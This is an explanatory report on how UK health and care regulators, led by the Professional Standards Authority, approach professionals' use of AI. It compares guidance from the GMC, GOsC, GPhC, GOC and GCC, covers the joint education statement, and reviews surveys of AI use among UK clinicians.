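# UK health regulators' joint principles for professionals who use AI

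## The announcement, and who regulates whom in UK health care

On 17 September 2026 the Professional Standards Authority (PSA), which oversees the regulators of UK health and care professionals, promised to write shared principles for professionals who use artificial intelligence. The ten statutory regulators and an alliance of 28 Accredited Registers, which are voluntary registers for occupations such as counselling, made the same promise in the PSA's *Joint Statement of Intent on Supporting the safe, effective and ethical use* (2026). The statement did not include the principles themselves. *UK health regulators unite on professional use of AI*, published by ICT&health the next day, noted that the signatories still had to work out what they would require of each profession.

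The signatories plan to produce "high-level principles", a phrase Bone (2026) quoted for pharmacists in *Pharmacy regulator among health bodies committing to joint guidance on AI regulations*. How much such principles could change for a doctor or a counsellor depends on who already regulates their work. When a clinician in England uses an AI tool, up to three regulators are involved: one for the product, one for the organisation that provides the care, and one for the clinician.

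### Three regulators and one chest X-ray

Suppose a hospital in England buys software to read chest X-rays. A radiographer takes the X-ray, the software marks anything that might be a tumour, and a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in interpreting images) reviews the X-ray and the marks and signs a report. For one patient, the software marks nothing and the radiologist reports the X-ray as clear. A year later the patient is diagnosed with lung cancer, and a second look at the old X-ray shows the tumour.

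The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates the software. Its paper *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* considers AI from three perspectives, the first of which is the agency's role as a regulator of AI products. Software counts as a medical device when its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, so a tool that looks for tumours qualifies. Before selling the tool, the maker has to state what it is for, gather evidence that it is safe and performs as claimed, and put a UKCA or CE mark on it. If the device is above the lowest risk class, an independent "approved body" has to certify it before the maker applies the mark. The MHRA supervises those bodies and watches the market for devices that go wrong. *GP mythbuster 109*, a Care Quality Commission guidance page for family doctors, loosely describes the MHRA as assessing each device's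 risk and issuing the marks.

After the missed cancer, the MHRA would look at whether the software misses more tumours than its maker said it would, and whether the maker must correct or withdraw it. It would not judge whether the radiologist should have looked harder. Some AI tools are outside the MHRA's remit. A general-purpose chatbot that a doctor consults on a phone, for example, is usually not a medical device if its maker claims no medical purpose for it, so only the regulators of the hospital and the doctor would oversee its use.

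The hospital answers to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which registers, inspects and rates providers of health and adult social care in England. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own inspectorates. CQC inspectors ask whether a service is safe, effective, caring, responsive and well-led, as the NHS explains in *Understanding how the Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates health and social care*. None of the five questions is specifically about technology. On 21 May 2026 the CQC published a statement on AI. VODG, an association of charities that support disabled people, and the law firm Mills & Reeve, in *Regulator sets out its approach to artificial intelligence* (2026), both describe it as the CQC's first formal statement on the subject.

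The Care Quality Commission (CQC) statement, *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* (2026), says "We do not assess or approve specific technologies". The CQC instead applies the regulations it already enforces. Regulation 12, on safe care and treatment, requires safe equipment, and the CQC counts AI as equipment. Regulation 17, on good governance, covers risk management and the monitoring of outputs. Regulation 11, on consent, requires staff who ask a patient to agree to a treatment to know enough about it. The CQC also cites Regulations 9 and 10, which cover the information people need to make choices, and their privacy and fair treatment. VODG told its members that adult social care therefore has no separate AI rulebook.

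Alongside the regulations the CQC sets out eleven principles for providers. For the hospital with the X-ray software they come to roughly this:

- Buy a tool that meets the device rules, and assess the privacy risks before using it.
- Train the staff who will use it, and check that it gives accurate results for different groups of patients.
- Keep monitoring its output once it is in use, with a working system for reporting and investigating mistakes.
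- Give patients appropriate information about the part AI plays in their care.

So the CQC would ask whether the hospital had done these things. It would not decide whether the radiologist read the film carelessly, and its principles give the radiologist little guidance. Under one principle, AI may enhance human decision-making but not replace it. A hospital can infer from this that a person must remain in charge of the report, but not how closely that person must look at a film on which the software has found nothing. The CQC also lists unclear accountability and liability among the risks of AI and asks providers for clear mechanisms to deal with harm, but it does not settle who is accountable.

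Mills & Reeve read somewhat more into the statement, advising that providers must be able to explain how decisions are made and where human judgement is used. That seems a sensible interpretation, though the CQC did not put it as a requirement in those words. The CQC has decided that the presence or absence of AI does not predict a service's rating, but it is still considering how AI should affect registration, assessment and enforcement. According to Mills & Reeve, a pilot of the CQC's updated assessment framework was to run from June to October 2026, with an evaluation in November.

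The radiologist is registered with the General Medical Council (GMC) and the radiographer with the Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC). These bodies can examine whether an individual behaved as a competent and honest member of the profession should, which the MHRA and the CQC do not. They cannot rule on whether the software may be sold or whether the hospital was wise to buy it.

The missed cancer could be partly the fault of the maker, the hospital and the radiologist at once, but each regulator is responsible for only its own part. Digital Health's *Clinicians must lead on AI in healthcare, say medical bodies* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Royal College of Radiologists and other imaging and radiotherapy bodies asked for regulation with clear accountability across the whole system. The PSA's web page *Artificial intelligence and regulation* lists as open questions how professionals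 should exercise judgement alongside AI tools and how to assign responsibility when technology influences care.

### The ten statutory regulators

A statutory regulator is a body that Parliament has set up to register a profession, set its standards and act against members who are unfit to work. The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) oversees ten of them in the UK, and some cover more of the workforce than others.

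| Regulator | Whom it registers | Where |
|---|---|---|
| General Medical Council (GMC) | Doctors, physician associates, anaesthesia associates | UK |
| Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) | Nurses and midwives; nursing associates in England only | UK |
| Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC) | Fifteen professions, among them radiographers, physiotherapists, paramedics, dietitians and practitioner psychologists | UK |
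| General Dental Council (GDC) | Dentists and dental care professionals such as hygienists and dental nurses | UK |
| General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC) | Pharmacists and pharmacy technicians | Great Britain |
| Pharmaceutical Society of Northern Ireland | Pharmacists | Northern Ireland |
| General Optical Council (GOC) | Optometrists and dispensing opticians | UK |
| General Osteopathic Council (GOsC) | Osteopaths | UK |
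| General Chiropractic Council (GCC) | Chiropractors | UK |
| Social Work England | Social workers | England |

Social workers in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have regulators that the PSA does not oversee, so a promise by these ten bodies covers, among social workers, only those in England. The regulation of people and the regulation of providers also partly overlap, because the GPhC registers pharmacy premises and sets standards for them as well as regulating pharmacists. A pharmacy chain that installs an AI tool may therefore deal with the same regulator as the pharmacist who uses it.

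The regulators' core functions are much the same. The HCPC's include setting standards for training, skills and conduct, keeping a register of the professionals who meet them, and approving education programmes, according to its description of itself in GlobeNewswire's *The Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC) Chooses AI-Powered RedactXpert® SaaS* (2025). Professionals who lose their place on a statutory register can no longer practise their profession. An osteopath, for instance, must by law be on the General Osteopathic Council's register to practise in the UK, as the regulator explains in *Strengthening protection of the title osteopath* (2026).

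### Accredited Registers, and people on no register

Many health and care jobs don't require registration with a statutory body. NHS Employers' guide to the Professional Standards Authority gives counsellors and psychotherapists as examples. Anyone may open a counselling practice, even without training.

Accredited Registers partly fill this gap. A professional association keeps a list of practitioners who meet its entry requirements and agree to follow its code, and the PSA inspects the association and accredits the list if it is good enough. Practitioners choose whether to join. An Accredited Register can investigate complaints and strike a member off, much as the GMC can, but a counsellor who is struck off can lawfully go on seeing clients. The main penalty is lost work, since some employers and clients will only deal with people on an Accredited Register. In March 2026 the PSA published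 a single set of standards for both kinds of body, *Standards for Regulators and Accredited Registers (2026)*. According to NHS Employers' guide, the PSA was to apply them in its oversight and accreditation work from July. In them, the PSA accepts that regulators and registers have different powers but holds that the public should expect equally good protection from both. That is a demanding aim for AI, because a radiologist who breaches a shared principle could be barred from practising, while a counsellor could lose only their membership.

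Some people are on neither kind of register, such as counsellors who never joined one, healthcare assistants on wards, and support workers who help radiographers position patients. They also use AI, or soon will, but the joint principles cannot bind them directly. In a two-page summary published in April 2026, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the PSA concluded that employers' requirements and any future law on AI would have to protect the public from misuse by these people.

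### What the PSA can make the regulators do

The PSA, which heads the announcement, has limited powers and does not command the other 38 bodies. Its powers over regulators differ from its powers over Accredited Registers.

The PSA has two main powers over the statutory regulators. It audits their performance and reviews their decisions on practitioners' fitness to practise, according to the notes to *PSA welcomes National AI Commission report* (2026). The audit usually runs on a three-year cycle, with one intensive review and two years of lighter monitoring, as the PSA explains in its *Monitoring report* on the GOsC. Regulators are scored against the PSA's Standards, and the GOsC met all 18 in both 2023/24 and 2024/25. A regulator that falls short faces bad publicity and awkward questions from ministers and MPs, but the PSA cannot fine it. The second power has more force. If the PSA thinks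 that a regulator's panel has treated a practitioner too leniently to protect the public, it cannot change the decision itself, but it can appeal to the courts, and a judge can replace the decision.

The PSA does not write the regulators' codes, and its routine oversight gives it no power to add a paragraph on AI to them. When the General Dental Council drafted a new Framework for Professionalism, the PSA responded to the consultation like any other interested party. Its *Response to the General Dental Council's consultation on the Framework for Professionalism* (2026) welcomed the move towards broad principles and asked for clearer expectations to go with them, but the Council was free to disagree.

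The PSA has more power over the Accredited Registers in one way, because it decides whether to accredit them. It can attach conditions or withdraw accreditation, and an association that wants to keep the PSA's mark has to comply. But associations apply for the mark voluntarily and can give it up.

Otherwise, the PSA has to rely on persuasion. It has used what it calls its "convening powers" to set up a Regulatory Data and AI Group, where regulators and Accredited Registers meet regularly to compare practice and look for gaps in existing standards. The bodies also agreed to the joint statement voluntarily. The PSA could later build AI into the Standards it audits against, which would probably be more consequential.

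### How a professional code works

Every statutory regulator publishes a code, such as the GMC's *Good medical practice* or the GOsC's *Osteopathic Practice Standards*. The codes are built similarly and set out broad duties, such as working within the limits of one's competence, keeping clear records, getting consent, protecting confidentiality and speaking up when patients are at risk. These duties are deliberately general and seldom mention a technology. They apply to the radiologist in the example whether or not any software is running. The GPhC takes the same position, according to pharmacy.biz. It says pharmacy professionals must meet its standards at all times, including when they use AI, and stay personally accountable for their decisions.

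Guidance sits below the code and explains what a duty means in a particular situation. The General Osteopathic Council (GOsC) issued interim guidance on AI in May 2025. According to its *GOsC response to MHRA call for evidence*, the guidance is meant to help osteopaths understand how to comply with the existing Practice Standards if they use AI. The guidance creates no new offence, but it makes it harder for an osteopath to argue later that nobody could have known what the Standards required.

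Behind both stands fitness to practise, the process by which a regulator investigates a registrant and can restrict or end their right to work. In outline it would go like this for the radiologist:

1. Someone complains to the GMC, perhaps the patient's family or the hospital.
2. The GMC decides whether the complaint is serious enough to investigate. If it is, staff collect records and usually an expert's opinion on the standard of the work.
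3. Case examiners, normally one doctor and one lay person, decide whether to close the case, give a warning, agree restrictions with the doctor, or send it to a tribunal.
4. The tribunal establishes the facts on the balance of probabilities. It then decides whether they amount to something like misconduct or deficient performance, and whether the doctor's fitness to practise is impaired *now*, which is a question about future risk as much as past error.
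5. If it is, the tribunal can impose conditions, suspend the doctor or erase the doctor's name from the register.

A single missed tumour would seldom get that far, because radiologists also miss things without software, and an honest mistake is not usually misconduct. Routinely signing off the software's output without looking at the films could be misconduct.

The code and its guidance matter most at the fourth step, because the tribunal judges the registrant's conduct against them. If the guidance required radiologists to form their own view of a film before looking at the software's marks, a tribunal could ask whether this radiologist had done so. Without that requirement, the tribunal has to reason from the general duty of competence and rely on expert witnesses to explain what careful colleagues do. Those colleagues may not yet agree on how to use a new technology. A principle on AI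 therefore gains most of its force once a regulator has put it into a code or guidance. If it stays in a joint document that no regulator has adopted, a registrant's lawyer can fairly question its standing.

Regulators can usually revise guidance without new legislation, so guidance can change fairly quickly when they agree on what to write. The legislation behind it changes more slowly. In a consultation opened in March 2026, *Reforming the General Medical Council legislative framework*, the government conceded that the system for regulating healthcare professionals is out of date and makes it difficult for the GMC and the NMC to protect the public quickly and adapt to change.

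## 2023 to mid-2026: each regulator applies its own standards to AI

In a White Paper of 29 March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government set out five broad principles, including safety, fairness and accountability. It left existing regulators to apply them in their own sectors instead of creating a regulator for AI. It also chose to regulate how people use AI rather than the technology itself. The Pharmacists' Defence Association, which represents individual pharmacists, welcomed the plan. It had already warned that some systems that run clinical checks in pharmacies could harm patients, according to Pharmacy Business' *PDA welcomes government's move to regulate AI systems used in pharmacy*.

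The PSA was more worried. In its June 2023 *Response to the Government consultation on the White Paper*, it complained mainly that the government seemed to have overlooked the regulators of people. Regulating the use of AI means considering its users, and in health care many of them answer to a professional regulator. The PSA understood that officials had had little contact with those regulators, or with the Accredited Registers, while developing the proposals. The consultation documents often mentioned businesses but seldom the NHS or local authorities. The PSA feared that this had created a "policy gap" over professional regulation, and it offered to put officials in touch with the bodies it oversees.

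The PSA also doubted that the regulators could agree with one another. They work under different laws, and by one count 126 bodies have some regulatory role over NHS providers. If each body applied the principles in its own way, a clinic might break one regulator's rules by following another's. The PSA thought that regulators usually wanted to work together but that their structures and legislation made this difficult, so a consistent approach with no gaps might not be feasible. It offered to help the bodies it oversees apply the principles consistently, and it took on roughly that role in September 2026.

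The PSA wanted ministers to lead in deciding who is responsible when AI contributes to a patient's care. It argued that professional regulators could not decide this alone, because the answer also depends on product regulation, liability schemes and perhaps new law. It also admitted that it was not expert in AI and that its sector needed to develop that expertise.

Over the next two and a half years, each regulator worked out how its own standards applied to AI, and some got much further than others. They published nothing jointly on AI during that time.

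### Doctors, osteopaths and pharmacists

The GMC put very little about AI into the 2024 edition of its code, *Good medical practice*. Paragraph 73 requires doctors to report adverse incidents involving medical devices, and the GMC added "software, diagnostic tests, and digital tools" as examples because doctors had said the guidance could be clearer. The addition covers AI tools that are medical devices, so a bad answer from a general-purpose chatbot may fall outside it.

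The GMC explains how the rest of the code applies to AI in an undated set of questions and answers, *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, which was on its website in June 2026. It expects doctors to use their judgement in applying the existing principles to AI, as they would with other medical devices. Doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when using it. They should discuss the technology with patients, including its uncertainties, its limitations and the alternatives. They must work within their competence, and the GMC thinks they will probably be expected to train in using AI. A doctor who believes a system puts patients at risk should follow the GMC's usual advice on raising concerns.

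The GMC also says that whoever creates, tests or updates a tool, whether a developer, an employer or a doctor, remains responsible for that work once the tool is in use. The radiologist who missed the tumour while using software would therefore answer for the report, but not for a fault in an update that somebody else had installed. However, the GMC's answers do not explain how to check an AI tool's output, such as whether a radiologist should study the film before looking at the software's marks.

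Osteopaths have had more detailed advice since 12 May 2025, although theirs is a much smaller profession. The GOsC began with a committee paper in June 2024, *Artificial intelligence (AI) and implications for osteopathic regulation*. It later wrote in a blog post that it had "decided to step into this space" partly because professionals in other fields were asking their regulators for clarity. In *Interim guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence in osteopathic practice published* (2025), it promised to review the advice regularly.

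The GOsC advice has four parts, on accountability, AI literacy, transparency and consent, and patient safety and confidentiality. After each of the last three, the GOsC lists the existing practice standards that apply. It does not expect osteopaths to be technical experts, but they should at least be able to tell a patient what a tool does, its risks and benefits, and what happens to the patient's information. The GOsC warns that AI tools can present false information as fact, and that their advice might not suit every patient.

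Much of the rest is about running a small practice. Osteopaths have to find out where a tool stores patient data and whether the supplier uses the data to train its AI. They are responsible for adequate cyber security and should consider whether their insurer needs to know that they use AI. The GOsC warns that sharing confidential data with free public tools would probably breach confidentiality. An osteopath who practises alone doesn't have the specialist staff who would do much of this work in a large hospital.

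The GPhC published its position statement, *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in pharmacy*, on 20 April 2026. Because the GPhC regulates pharmacies as well as professionals, it could set out what it expects of both.

The GPhC expects pharmacists and technicians to understand an AI tool's purpose, limitations and biases, and to be trained to use it. They should review its output "for accuracy, bias or misleading information". They should also explain to patients how AI is being used in their care, including any risks or benefits, and seek consent where necessary. They must be ready to explain how they exercised their judgement. If someone complains, the GPhC will use its established procedures and may investigate whether the professional relied on a tool without using proper clinical judgement.

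Pharmacy owners and superintendent pharmacists (the senior pharmacists responsible for how a pharmacy business operates) have separate duties:

- They must carry out due diligence to make sure that a tool is safe, suitable and used for its intended purpose.
- They need clear governance, including risk assessments and data security.
- They must provide suitable training, so that staff understand the system and its limitations.
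- They must monitor and review the tool as part of routine quality and risk management.

Owners must be able to demonstrate all this when an inspector visits. Inspections give the GPhC a way to find problems before a patient complains, which the GMC lacks because it does not inspect hospitals. The duties could soon matter a good deal to some owners. Chemist+Druggist's *GPhC publishes new position statement on AI in pharmacy* reported that one company, MedPal AI, said it had dispensed 41,600 prescription items from an automated distribution centre in March 2026.

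The GPhC is strictest about revalidation, in which pharmacists and technicians submit records of their learning and reflection to stay on the register. They may use AI responsibly and openly to help with these records, but not to write a full submission or falsify information. Anyone who does either may face investigation. This seems reasonable, since the regulator learns nothing about a pharmacist from a reflective account written by a chatbot. The GOsC also lists support for reflection as a possible use of AI, but its interim guidance sets no comparable limit.

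It is unclear whether the Pharmaceutical Society of Northern Ireland has published an equivalent for the pharmacists it regulates.

### Optometrists and chiropractors

The optical and chiropractic regulators address technology in their standards, which gives the wording more weight than separate advice would have. But the wording covers digital or new technology in general.

Two clauses in the GOC's *Standards of Practice for Optometrists and Dispensing Opticians*, in force since 1 January 2025, cover digital technologies. Standard 5.3 requires optometrists and dispensing opticians to be aware of current good practice, including developments in digital technologies. Standard 7.8 requires them to apply professional judgement when they use data from such technologies to make decisions. Neither clause mentions AI, but the GOC consulted on them under the heading of digital technologies "including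 artificial intelligence".

Only 39 people and organisations responded to the consultation as a whole. Of these, 22 agreed that the new wording on digital technologies set suitable minimum expectations, six disagreed and seven skipped the question. In one objection the GOC published, an optometrist feared punishment for not using an available technology, such as optical coherence tomography (a scan of the layers of the retina). The Association of Optometrists pointed out that head offices often choose the technology, so individual optometrists have no control over it. It also doubted that ordinary clinicians could challenge a system whose workings they cannot see, or always explain it to patients. Another respondent asked why anyone needed to be told to use professional judgement.

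In response to the first objection, the GOC said that optometrists do not have to use digital technologies, but if they do, they must use them appropriately and apply their judgement. It promised to look at employers' responsibilities when it reviewed its separate standards for optical businesses. It did not change the wording of the two clauses, so an optometrist still has to work out what judgement means when the system's reasoning is hidden.

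Chiropractors have been subject to a new code, the GCC's *The Code of Professional Practice* (2024), since 1 January 2026. Its principles and standards do not name AI either, but standard D14 requires chiropractors to understand the risks and benefits to the patient "before using any new technology", and to obtain the patient's valid consent. Other standards require them to adapt to advancing technology to protect patients' information, and to keep records that accurately represent each interaction with a patient. A chiropractor who filed an AI-drafted note without reading it could breach the duty on records.

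### Nurses, dentists, social workers and the HCPC's fifteen professions

In mid-2026, the other regulators for which there is evidence were still gathering information or had promised guidance for later. Their registrants had only general standards to follow.

Nurses, midwives and nursing associates follow the NMC's *The Code* (2015), which dates from January 2015 and was updated for nursing associates in October 2018. The NMC is now rewriting it. More than 12,500 people had answered its initial survey by November 2025, and respondents wanted clearer standards on the safe use of AI, according to the NMC's *Initial feedback on the Code calls for greater focus on AI* (2025). The NMC planned to consult in September 2026. In *About the Code and revalidation*, it says only that the new code is "likely" to cover AI. According to the NMC's *Survey of nursing and midwifery workforce seeks views on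 AI and workplaces*, the new code is due in autumn 2027. That is more than four years after the White Paper.

On 23 July 2026, the HCPC promised to publish information that autumn on how its registrants could meet its standards when they use AI (*New research into the use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It had also hired the research company Ipsos UK to find out how members of its fifteen professions use the technology. Until the information is published, radiographers and paramedics have the HCPC's *Standards of conduct, performance and ethics*, with headings such as "Respect confidentiality" and "Manage risk".

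Social Work England commissioned two studies, both carried out in spring 2025, and summarised them in *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work*. The Open University reviewed the literature, and the charity Research in Practice surveyed and interviewed people in the field. The studies found that it was not always clear whether the social worker, the line manager or the maker of the software was accountable for what an AI tool produced. Social workers also said that getting consent to record a meeting was fairly simple, but became harder when the person was vulnerable or lacked capacity.

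Research in Practice recommended that Social Work England consider whether to update its professional standards. The regulator endorsed the recommendations from both studies and said it would work out how to respond. In May 2026, Social Work England and Skills for Care, a workforce body, held a summit on AI for around 400 people, which the regulator described in *Exploring AI in social work practice* (2026). None of these steps amounts to guidance on AI. Islington Council in London tells social workers in its staff manual, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care*, that there is no statutory guidance on AI in adult social care but that their professional standards still apply.

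Dentists and dental care professionals also appear to have no AI guidance from their regulator, the GDC. In September 2024 the GDC commissioned a research review, *Artificial Intelligence in Dental Service Provision* (2025), which it published in August 2025. Researchers at the University of Plymouth analysed 45 studies from 12 countries, including 18 from China and 13 from the United States. None came from the UK, as the GDC (2025) acknowledged, so the review covers what the technology does but provides very little evidence of how British dentists use it.

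The general standards apply to AI, but some are only distantly related to it. Imperial College London's *An Introduction to Using AI* matches the college's AI training to the professional codes. The relevant clauses for dentists include one on misleading advertising and another on what patients may want to know before treatment. Those for nurses include a much more useful one, a duty to take account of "human factors and system failures" in reducing mistakes. A careful nurse could infer from it that people tend to trust machines too readily, but would have to make the connection alone.

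Professional associations have filled some of the gaps. The British Dental Association's *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in dental practice* advises practices on data protection risks and the limits of AI-generated advice. The Chartered Society of Physiotherapy's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) principles in action* offers principles that physiotherapists can use as a checklist, deciding for themselves which are relevant. The British Association of Social Workers wrote its own guidance on generative AI and called on regulators to issue theirs, according to Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*.

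Draft sections in the College of Optometrists' *Guidance for Professional Practice New Sections 2026* (2026) go further than the regulators in some respects. They would require optometrists to be able to override an AI output when their clinical judgement differs, and they say optometrists should declare their use of AI in a patient's care. The College cannot remove anyone from the register, but an expert witness might cite its guidance as evidence of good practice.

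### Where the texts agree and differ

Five regulators have written texts on AI or new technology that currently apply to professionals. The table compares these texts and includes general duties only where they fill an obvious gap.

| Regulator and date | Checking outputs | Competence and training | Telling patients | Confidentiality | Responsibility for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMC, undated | Nothing specific | Work within competence and keep up to date; training likely | Discuss the technology, its limitations and other options | Nothing specific | Doctors answer for their decisions; those who make, test or update tools answer for that work |
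| GOsC, May 2025 | Consider outputs carefully; they may be false, biased or unsuitable | Understand the tool well enough to use it safely | Discuss the tool, in detail that depends on the risk; consider what consent is needed | Free public tools would probably breach it; check storage, security and use of data for training | Osteopaths are fully accountable and cannot pass this to AI, developers or employers |
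| GPhC, April 2026 | Review for accuracy, bias and misleading information | Have relevant training; know the tool's purpose and limitations | Explain the use of AI, with risks and benefits; seek consent where necessary | Check how the tool stores, uses and shares information | Pharmacists and technicians are personally accountable; owners have their own duties |
| GOC, January 2025 | Apply professional judgement to data from digital technologies | Be aware of developments in digital technologies | General duties on information and consent | General duty | Professionals are personally responsible, whatever an employer directs |
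| GCC, January 2026 | General duty to keep accurate records | Understand risks and benefits before using new technology | Obtain valid consent | Adapt to new technology to protect information | Professionals are personally responsible, whatever an employer directs |

All five regulators make the professional responsible for the decision. This was the easiest point to agree on, because their codes already did so. The GOC and the GCC use almost the same sentence, which is about instructions from employers and colleagues rather than AI. The regulators differ more on what a responsible professional has to do.

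Suppose a doctor and a pharmacist use the same AI tool to check a patient's medicines for interactions. The GPhC has told pharmacists in writing to review the tool's answer for accuracy and bias. The GMC's advice on AI contains no such instruction, so the doctor has to infer it from the general duty to provide good care. Both would look careless if they accepted a plainly absurd answer. If the error were less obvious, a panel could cite a specific expectation against the pharmacist but not against the doctor.

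The regulators differ more sharply on consent. One example is the AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The GCC requires chiropractors to obtain and record valid consent before recording a patient, and D14 also requires consent for new technology. The GOsC uses transcription software as its example of how much consent a tool needs, and says the osteopath would mention it in the privacy notice. This suggests that a notice is enough, so if a chiropractor and an osteopath used the same scribe, only the chiropractor would have to ask for consent. The osteopath might still ask, since the GOsC also wants AI tools discussed with patients.

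Regulators differ on what a professional should do when an AI tool makes a mistake. The GMC requires doctors to report adverse incidents involving medical devices. The GPhC expects pharmacists to raise concerns about AI errors in line with the duty of candour, the duty to be open when care goes wrong. Osteopaths should know how to raise a concern with the tool's provider. A sensible professional might do all three, but a supplier may not tell anyone else about a private complaint. Reports to a public body would be more useful for spotting a fault that affects many clinics.

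The regulators also differ on who is responsible for choosing a safe tool. A pharmacy owner must carry out due diligence, while the GMC recognises that many doctors have no part in buying or updating technology. Their regulator tells osteopaths to consider for themselves whether the appropriate regulators have approved a tool. Some of this variation makes sense, because a self-employed osteopath is both the clinician and the business. There is less reason for the guidance to differ on confidentiality. A doctor can paste a patient's history into a free chatbot as easily as an osteopath can, but only the osteopath's AI guidance warns about this. The doctor must apply the GMC's general rules on confidentiality.

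None of the five specifies how much checking is enough. A pharmacist who reviews an AI-drafted note might skim it, read it closely or compare it with a recording, and the GPhC does not say which it expects. Regulators have reason to leave this open, because the right amount depends on the tool and the risk, and detailed rules would date quickly. But this is also where busy professionals most need help. Regulators and patients considered whether the existing standards were good enough at a PSA workshop in early 2026.

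### The education statement of February 2026

In February 2026 six of the regulators published their first joint text on AI, *Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in health and care professional education*. It sets out principles for the universities and other providers whose courses they approve. The regulators were concerned that students who relied too heavily on AI might lose core skills or accept biased and misleading answers, and so put patients at risk later.

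The announcements differ on who signed. The HCPC (2026) described a collaboration of five regulators and left out the General Chiropractic Council (GCC). The GOsC, in *Joint statement on use of AI in health and care professional education is published*, counted six including itself, which matches the list in the education statement: the GCC, the GOC, the GOsC, the GPhC, the HCPC and the Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons. The Royal College regulates vets and is not one of the ten bodies that the PSA oversees.

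Only five of the ten regulators signed. The GMC and the NMC, which regulate doctors and nurses, did not, and neither did the GDC, Social Work England or the Pharmaceutical Society of Northern Ireland. The signatories did not explain why the others were absent. The PSA's 2023 doubts about whether regulators could agree look partly justified, although five of them did agree on a fairly narrow subject.

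The GCC said that an inter-regulatory group on education had developed the text, partly to help providers whose courses need approval from more than one regulator. If the GPhC, the HCPC and the GOC each made different demands about AI, a university that trains pharmacists, physiotherapists and optometrists would need three policies for students who may share lectures and software. The signatories therefore recommended that such providers consider the principles centrally. A university that also trains doctors and nurses would still have to deal with two regulators that had not signed.

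The principles fall under four headings:

- **Accountability.** Students, staff and providers make clear where and how they use AI. Students answer for their own use and follow their institution's policy.
- **Academic integrity.** Providers keep their assessments reliable and valid now that students have easy access to AI, and students must still meet the professional standards.
- **AI literacy.** Staff have the skills to teach and assess the subject. Students learn to spot biased or inaccurate content and to protect patients' confidentiality, and providers give them fair access to AI tools.
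- **Preparation for practice.** Students learn the practical, legal and ethical use of AI, and how to explain their use of it to patients.

Under the last heading, the signatories ask students to show "AI explainability", which they define as understanding how decisions are made and being able to explain their own use of AI clearly, including the risks. Taken literally, this is demanding. The Association of Optometrists had already told the GOC that normal clinicians may be unable to challenge some algorithms, and the GOsC does not expect qualified osteopaths to be technical experts. A student could probably satisfy the principle by explaining what a tool does and where it tends to fail, but the wording seems to require more.

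The education statement is also fairly mild. The signatories say that providers "should consider" the principles, and that they would welcome seeing how providers have done so. Each regulator still checks courses in its own way. In April 2026, the GPhC published supplementary advice, *The use of Artificial Intelligence in education and training* (2026), which it uses when it accredits pharmacy courses. The HCPC went further in September by revising its education standards, which will require its providers to ensure that technology is used appropriately, ethically and effectively in teaching and assessment.

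## 2025 and 2026: how much professionals use AI, and what goes wrong

Estimates of how many UK health professionals use AI range from about a quarter to nine in ten. Much of the gap comes from when researchers asked, whom they asked and what they counted as use. The surveys more consistently show that many professionals use chatbots they found for themselves, often in workplaces with no AI policy.

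### Doctors

The most detailed figures on GPs come from *How are GPs using AI?* (2025), which the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, wrote with the Royal College of General Practitioners. In the college's annual survey, 598 of the 2,108 GPs who responded (28%) said they currently used AI tools in their clinical practice. Optum UK, a health technology company, helped pay for the report and its focus groups.

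In England, 31% of GPs used AI, compared with 9% in Northern Ireland. GPs in affluent areas were more likely to use it than those in deprived areas (35% compared with 27%), mainly because fewer practices in deprived areas provided it.

Of the GPs who used AI, 57% used it for notes and documentation and 28% to support clinical decisions. Since only 28% of GPs used AI, roughly 8% of all GPs used it for clinical decisions. Research Live's *Seventh of the public using AI for health advice* gives the same 8% in its account of work by King's College London. The research company Focaldata surveyed 2,093 UK adults for that work in March 2026, and their average guess was that 39% of GPs used AI for clinical decisions.

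A separate survey of about 1,000 GPs asked only about generative AI, the kind that writes text. A quarter used it in clinical practice, up from 20% in 2024, according to Pulse's *AI adoption in UK general practice ‘unsupervised and fragmented’, finds study*. About 95% of all respondents had received no professional training in it.

Hospital doctors gave similar answers. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) surveyed its members in June 2025, and 31% of the 571 who answered said they used AI in clinical practice at least weekly. Another 6% used it monthly, 33% rarely and 30% never. The RCP had emailed 18,808 people, so only about 3% answered this question, and doctors with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply.

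Pulse's *Doctors increasingly using AI and seeing benefits, finds GMC report* describes an earlier GMC-commissioned survey of 1,000 doctors, of whom 29% had used at least one AI system in the previous year. More than half of those users did so at least once a week. But many doctors were unsure which of their technologies counted as AI, according to the GMC's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine*. For example, a radiologist whose viewing software uses AI to sort the worklist might sincerely say they don't use AI.

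An August 2026 survey found that 90% of 1,000 NHS healthcare professionals used AI in their clinical work (Robinson, 2026, *Survey*). The polling company Censuswide ran the survey across primary, secondary and community care and excluded trainees (Lagonsin, 2026, *Nine in 10 NHS staff use AI in their work, survey says*). Heidi, which makes an AI scribe, paid for it. A month earlier, Heidi had agreed to supply its scribe across the NHS in the Midlands, so it had an obvious interest in showing that staff already used AI and wanted more of it.

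Some of the results are also less striking than they look. In Heidi's survey, 94% had "increased or maintained" their use of AI over the past year, but someone who never uses AI could also count as having maintained their use.

Still, use has probably risen quickly since 2025. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that over 80% of 1,692 physicians used AI professionally, double the share in 2023. Its count included uses such as summarising research, which a British GP asked about "clinical practice" might leave out. It seems safe to say that between a quarter and a third of UK doctors used AI in 2025 and that more do now, but it is hard to judge how many more from a supplier's survey.

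### Dentists, pharmacists and nurses

The Dental Defence Union (DDU), which supports dental professionals when they face claims and complaints, surveyed 242 of them. According to *More than half of dental professionals using AI despite concerns* (2026), published on 3 November, 54% used AI in clinical practice. They most often used generative tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot, followed by AI scribes. Only 11.3% of all respondents used clinical decision support such as AI-assisted radiography. A few used AI to translate patients' histories into English, where the dentist would struggle to notice a mistake.

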